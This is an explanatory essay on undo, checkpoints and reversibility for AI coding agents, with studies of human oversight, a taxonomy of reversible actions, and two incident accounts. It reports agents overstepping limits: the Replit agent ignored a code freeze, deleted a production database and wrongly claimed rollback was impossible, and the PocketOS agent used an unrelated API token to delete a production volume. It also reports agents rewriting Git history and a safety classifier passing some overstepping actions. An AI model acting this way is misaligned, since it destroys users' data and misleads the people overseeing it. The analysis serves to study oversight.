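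But Kutscher also advises defenders to respond faster, treating routine malware alerts as signs that a serious intrusion is about to begin. Kutscher intends stronger backups to accompany quick action, and gives no example of a company that waited because its backups were safe. Backups also don't help with stolen data, since the thief still has copies after the files are restored.

The case for fast containment is stronger for data theft. If an intruder needs five minutes to steal data and an analyst needs thirty to respond, a system that isolates the machine at once may save the data, and someone can reconnect the machine if the alarm was false. The October shutdowns are good evidence that people act sooner when they can reverse the action, but weaker evidence about giving software that authority, because people made most of those decisions.

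Containment is also more disruptive when software applies it widely. One mistaken signal could isolate thousands of machines at once, which would look much like the failure of July 2024 to their users. If the software also revokes the administrators' credentials, it locks out the people who could reverse its mistake. Limiting how many machines the software may isolate without approval would reduce the risk of a mass outage, and a separate emergency account would reduce the risk of a lockout.

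Patching is harder to classify. CrowdStrike found that, for flaws with working attack code available publicly, 88 per cent of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release, which favours installing patches quickly. But Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch existed, and quick installation cannot prevent attacks that come before the patch. The 2024 crash and the NSA outage both show the risk of assuming that an update can always be undone.

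Defenders can partly avoid this problem by taking a reversible step first to gain time for a riskier one. Cloudflare's filter gave site operators some protection while they prepared to patch. Some websites were still offline the day after the PHP announcement because their operators were waiting for patches or testing them, according to James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute. They had shut their sites down early, which they could reverse, and were taking longer over the patch.

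## Coding agents with checkpoints and undo

People who use AI agents to write software must decide how much ordinary work to hand over and how closely to watch the agent, usually without the kind of threat that leads a website operator to shut a site down early. A coding agent can read a project, edit its files, run commands and test the result, often taking many steps without stopping. If users can undo whatever goes wrong, they have less reason to approve each step or keep the harder tasks for themselves.

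### What a checkpoint saves

Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (2025) announced checkpoints for the company's coding agent on 29 September of that year. Anthropic's documentation describes how they work:

1. Each time the user sends a prompt, Claude Code creates a checkpoint.
2. As the agent works, the program keeps earlier versions of the files that the agent changes with its editing tools.
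3. If the user dislikes the result, they open a menu of their earlier prompts and choose one.
4. Claude Code restores the files, the conversation or both to that point.

Restoring the conversation matters because the agent would otherwise carry on as if the discarded work still existed. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint.

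Other products save different things at different moments. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a broader snapshot that the company's online app builder takes when its agent finishes a feature or reaches another milestone. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes how Hermes Agent can also take a snapshot before running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that might delete or overwrite files.

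| | Claude Code | Replit Agent | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it saves | At each user prompt | At milestones | Before file edits and destructive shell commands, at most once per folder in each turn |
| What it can restore | Files changed with its editing tools; the conversation | Files, installed packages, settings, the conversation and, if the user asks, the development database | Project files; the latest exchange with the user |
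| What it leaves out | Changes made by shell commands and most subagents; linked files | The production database | Files over 10 megabytes; work inside containers |
| On by default? | Yes | Yes | No |

A subagent is an agent that does part of another agent's job. A production database holds the data of an app's real users, and a development database is used for building and testing. A rollback in Replit doesn't restore even the development database unless the user ticks a box, so a user who overlooks the box can end up with old code and newer data.

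The gaps in Claude Code's checkpoints involve commonly used features. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, mostly Claude Code users. Shell commands made up more than 45 per cent of the agents' tool calls, and in 48 per cent of Claude Code sessions the agent passed a task to a subagent. Many shell commands only search files or run tests, so the share of changes that the checkpoints miss must be smaller, but nobody has published that figure.

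Anthropic therefore tells developers to keep using version control software such as Git, which stores a project's history. But version control stores only what someone has committed, and neither it nor checkpoints can retrieve a sent email.

An undo record can also fail while the agent keeps working. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that logs each file operation so that one command can reverse it. If OpenDev cannot write to the log on disk, it notes the failure and continues.

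### A rule for handing over work

The earlier rule for acting on an alarm does not fit a developer who has no alarm to answer. This developer has to compare what delegation is worth with what it might break. Let *B* be the value of handing over a task, *q* the chance that the agent makes a serious error, and *H* the harm if the error stands. The developer recovers with probability *r*, at a cost of *c*. Delegating is worthwhile if

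*B* > *q*[(1 − *r*)*H* + *rc*]

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Suppose *B* = 1, *q* = 0.02, *H* = 100 and *c* = 1.

| Chance of recovery (*r*) | Expected loss | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | No, but only just |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | Yes |

The decision changes at a recovery rate *r* of about 0.51. Because the loss falls steadily as *r* rises, even a mediocre undo button can change the decision. The fallback in the alarm rule, by contrast, helped little unless it was nearly certain to survive.

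Within one company, the same backups can therefore weaken the security team's case for preemptive autonomy and increase routine delegation to coding agents. Delegation increases because the backups make it less risky to let an agent work on the company's code.

More delegation can increase the total damage even though each task has become safer. A developer who delegated none of these tasks had none of these errors. If *r* rises to 0.9 and the developer delegates 100 of them, they should expect two serious errors and roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one is beyond repair. The total expected loss is about 22, against a benefit of 100. The developer benefits overall, but a customer whose data the agent deletes may not.

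The rule also leads to bad decisions when people overestimate *r*. Someone who believes *r* is 0.9 will delegate the task. If *r* is really 0.3, because the agent does most of its damage through shell commands, the expected loss is 1.41 and the task was not worth delegating.

Recovering from an agent's error also takes more than one click. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents and saw them repeatedly check the work, diagnose the error, correct it and then redo what followed. The later someone notices an error, the more good work a rollback discards.

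*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures from real use. The study used an AI model to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done, and the model found 16,118. The only harm in 90.5 per cent of them was extra effort or lost trust. The agent had done damage that was easy to reverse in 8.44 per cent, and damage that was hard to reverse in 0.07 per cent, or 11 cases.

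That is one damaging episode for every 15 sessions, with more than 99 per cent of the damage easy to reverse. An *r* of 0.99 would justify a great deal of delegation, but the model's severity ratings matched human experts' only 64 per cent of the time, and the method could not find damage that no developer complained about. The 11 bad cases also tended to be ones that a checkpoint could not undo. Five affected systems outside the project. In others, agents rewrote a project's Git history, deleting uncommitted work, or finalised a release without permission.

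### How much freedom users give

The largest published data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 tool calls, which are individual actions taken by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

At that time, Claude Code asked before each action by default, but users could let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one prompt and the next.

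Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

The study's figures on risk come from the tool calls, which are not from Claude Code itself. About 73 per cent of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model made these judgements from each call's context, which did not establish whether the action took place in a live system or a test.

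A rate of 0.8 per cent is less reassuring for long tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent making 100 tool calls would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one. But these actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most coding tasks would contain none and some customer-service tasks would contain many.

In an independent study by Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code users interrupted the agent in roughly 3.5 to 5 per cent of turns, a rate that held steady over the months of the study. They objected to its work after a further 46 per cent of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, whereas Anthropic had reported that on complex tasks it asks more often than people interrupt. These users were not passive, though developers who publish their sessions may not be typical.

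But they were delegating more. The share of "vibe coding" sessions, in which an agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, rose from under 20 per cent in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in recent months.

### Did undo cause any of this?

When Anthropic launched checkpoints, it said they "let you pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". Replit promises "fearless experimentation". Both statements match the delegation rule, but neither company published measurements to support its claim.

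Anthropic's usage study cannot provide a comparison of use with and without undo. Its figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, ten days before checkpoints were released, so nearly everyone in the sample had undo for nearly the whole period.

The longest turns in the study, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth began just as checkpoints became available, which suggests a possible link. But the same release also brought a new default model and a redesigned interface, and Anthropic was attracting new users throughout the period. Anthropic suggests growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as causes. Checkpoints may be one of those improvements, but the data cannot isolate their effect.

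No known study has compared how much users delegate when some have undo and others don't. The closest is an experiment in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), in which 37 participants supervised an agent through both an ordinary chat window and a control panel with checkpoints and a rollback button. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded work, so the agent was equally competent in each.

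Participants rated their trust in the agent at 5.54 out of 7 with the panel and 4.36 with chat. Eleven used rollback with the panel, 17 times in total, and two used it with chat, four times in total. Most of the rollbacks with the panel came in tasks whose script did not call for one. But the panel also showed which facts the agent was supposed to change or leave alone, and any of its features could have raised trust. The rule predicts what people will choose to delegate, and the participants did not make that choice.

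*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a smaller study, varied the task instead. Twenty computer science students used an agent for five everyday jobs and rated how much they wanted it to ask before acting. Sending an email to a professor scored 4.65 out of 5. Finding a file, comparing job offers, planning a schedule and checking an assignment all scored between 2.40 and 2.85. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who conceded having told it to send the email.

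This fits a rule that people hold back when *r* is near zero. But the email was also the only task that another person would see, so embarrassment in front of a professor might explain the result just as well as irreversibility. Pochampally and colleagues say their design cannot separate the two explanations.

Better evidence comes from a decision by Anthropic's engineers. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits to files inside the project skip this check, partly because people can review them through version control. Shell commands and actions outside the project still go to the classifier. The designers gave the agent the most freedom where its work is easiest to inspect and undo, much as the rule recommends.

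Nous Research turned Hermes Agent's checkpoints off by default, partly because "most users never use /rollback", though it gives no figures. People might still delegate more because rollback is available, even if they never use it. Or they might not be thinking about undo at all, in which case improving it would have very little effect on how much they delegate.

### Undo and attention

People may check less carefully for mistakes when they know they can reverse them. To some extent that is sensible, because a minute of checking is worth less when mistakes can be undone. In the example above, preventing a serious error saves 100 if nobody can undo it, but only about 11 if recovery works nine times in ten.

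But recovery depends on somebody noticing the error. If the undo button works nine times in ten but the developer spots only half of the serious errors, *r* is 0.45 and the expected loss is 1.11, which makes delegation a mistake again. Agents do not reliably catch the errors that developers miss. Among the episodes Tang and colleagues could see resolved, the agent corrected itself in 3 per cent and the developer had to object in 91 per cent. Their method exaggerates this contrast, because it started from developers' objections.

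People also miss errors when they are looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected what an agent had written, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a good deal. Better displays may not be enough to fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned interface made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but not noticeably more accurate.

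Some errors also survive into the finished product. Using an automatic security scanner, Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in their study developers' vibe-coded work, compared with 0.12 in code written entirely by people. The developers could have rolled back any of those lines if they had known there was a reason to.

None of this shows that *undo* made people careless. The experiment by Yang and colleagues offers very weak evidence that it doesn't have to. When asked what the agent had done, participants got everything right 57 per cent of the time with the rollback panel and 45 per cent with chat, and felt equally confident with both. But there were only about 20 answers for each version, and the panel displayed some of the relevant facts.

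Defenders of looser supervision reply that users never paid much attention when approving every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Because most of those requests are probably harmless, the company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

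The testers had none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic wanted to make auto mode the default, which it began doing a week after publishing the results. But the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. Users reject 39 per cent of the *plans* that Claude Code shows them before starting work, so they seem able to pay attention when an agent asks them something worth considering.

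However, the study compared step-by-step approval with an automatic check, not with a person who watches and can interrupt. The main evidence on that kind of monitoring is still the rise in interruptions among experienced users, which suggests that they are watching but is little evidence of what they catch. Anthropic classified 32 per cent of interruptions as supplying missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervision has to happen during the work, because reviewing the output afterwards does not reliably reveal errors. This supports monitoring in principle but does not show that people do it well.

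Monitoring and undo also work best together. Users usually interrupt an agent after it has started doing something wrong, so interruption helps most when they can also reverse what the agent has done. It can't stop a command that deletes a database in under a second. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) therefore proposes concentrating human attention just before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, instead of spreading it over every step. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents it examined, 37 clearly described how to monitor or trace what an agent did, but only two clearly described recovery. Some of those systems may have undocumented recovery tools, but a user who cannot find out what a rollback covers can only guess at *r*.

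*Can You Undo It?* (2026) likewise calls the existence of an undo command an "insufficient justification for autonomy". Auto mode partly follows this advice by aiming its checks at irreversible and destructive actions. But in an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, its classifier let 17 per cent through, usually because it treated a vague request as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which Claude Code's checkpoints would do little to reverse.

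## How much of what an AI agent does can be undone

The delegation rule uses a single number, *r*, for the chance of recovering from an agent's error, but that chance depends heavily on what the agent did. In *Can You Undo It?*, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can reverse them, and test whether some common undo methods work.

### Five classes of action

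| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Looking up a train time | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private document after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action with an acceptable result and a known cost | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
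| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a shared folder | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Emailing a confidential file to the wrong person | Never act without a person's permission |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone has saved the earlier state in full.
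- Whoever is restoring it already has permission to do so, without needing anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

A detailed log may record the earlier state, but an agent can't restore that state without permission to write it back. Permission matters here for the same reason legitimacy matters in nuclear command. Even with a log, an agent that deletes a post can't make people forget what they read.

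The classes apply to actions that work as intended, so they don't cover a faulty update like the one that crashed Windows machines in 2024. They also fit cyber defence poorly because changes to access or availability count as R3. An agent would have to ask before revoking a user's credentials or isolating a machine, even while an intruder was stealing data. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility should not replace judgements about severity, and the harm caused by waiting should be considered separately too.

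### Which tools fall into each class

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Sufi then reviewed a sample of the labels.

| Class | Tools | Share of all tools | Reviewed labels that Sufi agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
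| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 tools above R0, 115 (56.7 per cent) are in R4, and only 49 are in the two classes where someone can restore the earlier state or compensate at a known cost. These labels are drafts, and they don't measure how often agents use each tool or how often something goes wrong.

Sufi's ratings matched the draft labels for 75 of the 148 tools he rated, or 50.7 per cent. He chose a more serious class for 67 and a less serious one for six. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and agreement was poor in those classes, so weighting each class by its size would raise the match to about 74 per cent. But the ratings were not independent of the labels, because AI helped draft the labels and also proposed the ratings for 139 of the tools, which Sufi approved in batches.

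The R1 results are the most worrying, because R1 lets an agent change something first and tell the user later. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools to more serious classes, including five to R4. Some differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and who might see the change. For example, under the rules, deliberately sending content to an outsider is R4, but automatic notifications mostly don't affect the class. A reviewer who worries about the notifications will choose a higher class for the same tool.

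Many tools also come with hints from their makers about whether the tool only reads data or might destroy it. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes, the result differed from the draft label for 118 of 481 tools, partly because the hints have no way to mark an action as compensable. An agent that followed the hints would fail to request approval for 20 tools that need it under the draft labels, and would request it unnecessarily for 41 others.

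### When undo erases someone else's work

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one paragraph of a shared document and a colleague then improves another. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removes both the mistake and the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of recovering a file, and the results were the same for all four versions of their test file.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
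|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Removes the error | Removes the error | Removes the error |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone, with the error in it | Removes the error and keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. This returned the database to its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed even though the other user's row was gone.

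In Git, the version control software, the usual undo command could remove the wrong person's work. The agent saved a change to the project's history, and then a contributor saved another. The command undid only the latest change, so it removed the contributor's change from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on disk.

More selective methods did better. When an agent changed one row of a database and someone later changed another, restoring only the agent's row recovered its original value and kept the later change. If the later change was to the same row, the procedure left that row as it was.

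Recovery sometimes depended on details that an agent would be unlikely to know. After closing a browser tab, Waghmare and Sufi could recover unsaved text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a richer editor.

These small tests used cases chosen to probe particular claims about undo, and the later edits came one at a time, so the results can't supply a general value for *r*. But they show that the cost of recovery, *c* in the delegation rule, can be much higher than it first appears. In the earlier example, *c* was 1 and the harm from an uncorrected error was 100. With *r* at 0.9, delegation stops being worthwhile once *c* exceeds about 44. Restoring an old copy of a busy team's database might easily exceed that. A developer may also overlook this cost because it falls on other people.

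Merging avoids much of the loss, but it has to stop when two people have changed the same line. Even a careful undo system therefore sometimes needs a person with the authority to decide which version to keep.

### Would agents ask for approval less often?

AI agents might interrupt people less if they had to ask for approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi checked this on 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, did jobs such as changing flights and handling shop orders. They counted how often their system would have asked for approval, without rerunning the agent.

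In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the system would have produced 1,904 approval requests, nine more than a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. About 96 per cent of the requests came from simulated customer service, where the two rules produced the same number. Saving copies beforehand would have removed one request from the ordinary runs, because only one of their actions was a file change that qualified.

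The system was more useful against attacks. Another 949 runs contained planted malicious instructions. In 29 of them, Waghmare and Sufi could trace a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have asked before all 29 actions, compared with 18 under the simple rule. It would have caught the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Asking only about the most severe actions would have cut requests in the ordinary runs to 1,087, but would have caught only nine of the attacks.

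This is some evidence that recording which actions are reversible will not greatly reduce supervision, at least in customer service. However, the replay did not allow a pre-approved budget for compensable actions, and such a budget might have avoided many of the requests. The replay also could not measure how much work people would have chosen to delegate.

### Offsetting what nobody can erase

Database researchers worked out the logic of compensation long before AI agents existed. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with jobs that take hours or days and lock other users out of the records they need. It proposes splitting such a job into a series of smaller steps, called a saga, and giving each step a compensating step that offsets its effects. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. Either the whole job finishes or the system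 offsets everything it had completed.

They illustrated the method with airline seats. Suppose a saga makes the 101st booking on a flight and three other people then book. To cancel the saga's booking, the compensating step should subtract one from the current total of 104. If it restored the old total of 100, it would erase the other three bookings, just as restoring a whole file erases a colleague's edit.

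Other users can see a saga's unfinished work, so someone might give up on a flight because of a booking that the system later cancels. The compensating programs also have to survive a crash, because without them the system may be unable to reverse a half-finished job. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore suggested keeping backup copies of the programs or storing them in the database.

A saga's programmer normally knows the steps in advance, but an agent often chooses them as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, deal with this by logging each tool the agent uses. When a step fails, their system does the following:

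1. It tries the step again if the fault looks temporary.
2. It looks for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If neither works, it goes back through the log and compensates for each completed step, starting with the latest.

The system reverses "book flight", for instance, by running "cancel flight" with the confirmation number from the original booking. Developers can specify these pairs of actions, and a language model looks for any that are missing.

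In simulated airline customer service, agents with this system succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a standard agent. In a harder test, agents had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was rigged to fail, so they had to cancel the first two. Agents with the system did this in two of three attempts, and standard agents never did. When the system used a more advanced model, it failed all three times. Three attempts are too few to rank the methods, but cancelling even two simulated bookings was unreliable.

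Perera and colleagues also made the risky assumption that a tool has no side effects if their system cannot find a compensating action for it. They did so to avoid error messages that would interrupt harmless actions with no opposite, such as printing text. But the system could also treat an email tool as having no side effects, and a user might then believe the rollback was complete while the message was still in a customer's inbox. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats an unrecognised tool as irreversible, which is safer but causes more interruptions.

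### Waiting before an irreversible step

A system can also delay the irreversible part of a job until the rest has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The agent makes the reservations immediately because the system can cancel them, though the hotel charges a fee. The system holds the email in a queue. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

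In a test of this method, the system blocked all 500 emails it should have stopped and sent all 500 valid ones. The method works only if developers have correctly marked the action as irreversible, and it does not check whether the message is correct. If every booking succeeds but the agent has chosen the wrong week, the confirmation still goes out unless developers have added a separate check.

Offices can keep some work reversible by leaving it in draft. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, contrast a pending case note, which an official can correct before submission, with a completed filing, which takes a formal cancellation or appeal to reverse. They point out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A manager may catch a mistake before approving a filing, but the approval does not make it easier to withdraw.

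### The legal argument against relying on rollback

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that rollback may not work for AI agents at all. Rollback needs a clearly defined "safe state" to return to, and they think this may be impossible when an agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act. Article 14(4) requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "override or reverse" the output and to stop the system in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that its actions can technically be reversed. They also find that makers must design oversight measures, but that organisations using the systems have no clear duty to implement most of them. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules until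 December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

The best evidence against a broad version of this argument is that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put 21.5 per cent of tools in R4, but that figure counts tools rather than how often agents use them, and an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends. For most of what agents do, either there is nothing to undo or a safe state may well exist.

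The 0.8 per cent still amounts to about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the sample, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Anthropic sampled individual actions, so long coding jobs with many file edits counted for more than short jobs in other fields. The share could be considerably higher in medicine or finance. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned with consequential actions, and a low average does little to address that concern, because one leaked medical file can matter more than thousands of reversible edits.

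Their argument could go further. The experiments with files and databases show that even an ordinary edit may be unsafe to undo once other people have built on the new state.

But Article 14(4) does not depend entirely on reversal. It applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and it also covers a person's ability to disregard a system's output or decide not to use the system. An overseer can do both before an agent's draft is used or its queued email is sent. Holding back irreversible actions is a better way to comply with the law than promising to undo them. But it takes time, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that close oversight can remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

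Most research on agents has not yet addressed these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. None of them tested whether an agent could reverse its effects on outside systems after its authority had expired. For example, an agent might be able to identify the booking it needs to cancel but no longer have permission to cancel it.

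## Deleted databases and backups that did not survive

In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two small companies. Both owners at first believed much of the data was permanently lost, but both got it back within days.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, and was using Replit's agent to build an app for it without a developer. Most of the dates below come from The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

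| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July | Lemkin writes that he built a prototype in a few hours |
| 17 July | He has spent $607.70 beyond his subscription in three and a half days and is "not even mad about it" |
| 18 July | He reports that the agent has deleted the production database |
| 18 or 19 July | He reports that a rollback has restored it |
| 19 July | He goes back to work with the agent |
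| 20 July | He tries to freeze the code again, and the agent changes it within seconds |

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). SaaStr reports eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters. But The Register quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings just after he describes another fault, a database of 4,000 invented people, so the warnings may have been about that instead.

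Only these instructions enforced the freeze. At the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent could write to it. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback would reverse.

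SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have just given a plausible wrong answer. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known then what he knew by the time of the interview.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would give each app separate development and production databases and restrict the agent to the development database by default. Replit would also make restoring easier, give the agent the documentation it had lacked, and add a mode for planning without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but noted that users still could not enforce a code freeze.

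The shared database exposed the live data to the agent, but it is probably also why an ordinary rollback could restore that data. Once Replit separated the development and production databases, production needed its own recovery method. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a tool that returns the production database to a chosen moment, up to 7 days back on the cheaper Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. The tool does not restore the app's code, so a user may have to roll back both the database and the code, then publish the app again.

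### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system used for testing, when it hit a mismatch in some login credentials.
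2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. To do so, it needed an API token, a code that lets software act on an account. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation.

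The volume held the production database, which was deleted in nine seconds. The backups were deleted too because Railway kept them on the same volume, and Railway had warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane and Railway agree that the token gave access to far more than web addresses. Crane complained that every Railway token gave such broad access. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that the company had not made the choice obvious.

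Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion. The older interface that the agent used did not, and Railway's staff knew this. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command and asked for any surviving copy in the help thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

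By Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team recovered it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Besides the backups that customers set up, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. He did not say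 which copy Railway used, but the offsite one seems most likely.

Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to clarify what each token allows.

Both agents wrote contrite explanations afterwards. The one at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected to calling this a confession, because a language model asked to explain its actions will produce a suitable-sounding answer whatever the cause. The agent's explanation fits the sequence of events, but the best evidence of the cause is the command and the token that allowed it.

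### Which requirement failed?

A fallback has to be independent of whatever failed, available in time, controlled by someone with the authority to use it, and trusted by the person deciding. The PocketOS case involved two kinds of backup, which failed in different ways.

| Requirement | Replit's rollback | PocketOS's volume backups | Railway's offsite backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Yes | No, they shared a volume with the data | Yes |
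| In time | Yes, within about a day | No | No, rental companies spent Saturday without their records |
| Authority | Yes, Lemkin could start it | Yes, but there was nothing to restore | Only Railway's staff could use them |
| Belief | No, the agent denied that it would work | Yes, wrongly | No, Crane did not know about them |

Lemkin's rollback worked, but a user who trusted the agent's claim that it would not might never have tried it. Such a user would probably have started rebuilding the database by hand, and a later rollback would then have erased the new work. The rollback was sound because it ran on Replit's platform and did not depend on the agent's cooperation. Users should also have been able to find out that it was available without relying on the agent.

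PocketOS's own backups were not independent. Crane told Leib, "I thought we were protected", which was the opposite of the mistake Lemkin nearly made. The offsite copies were independent, and restoring the data from them took half an hour, but PocketOS waited about two days for it. Most of that time was spent finding out that the copies could be used and reaching someone who would use them. If the copies could also have restored the earlier customer's volume, Railway's employee made much the same mistake as Replit's agent.

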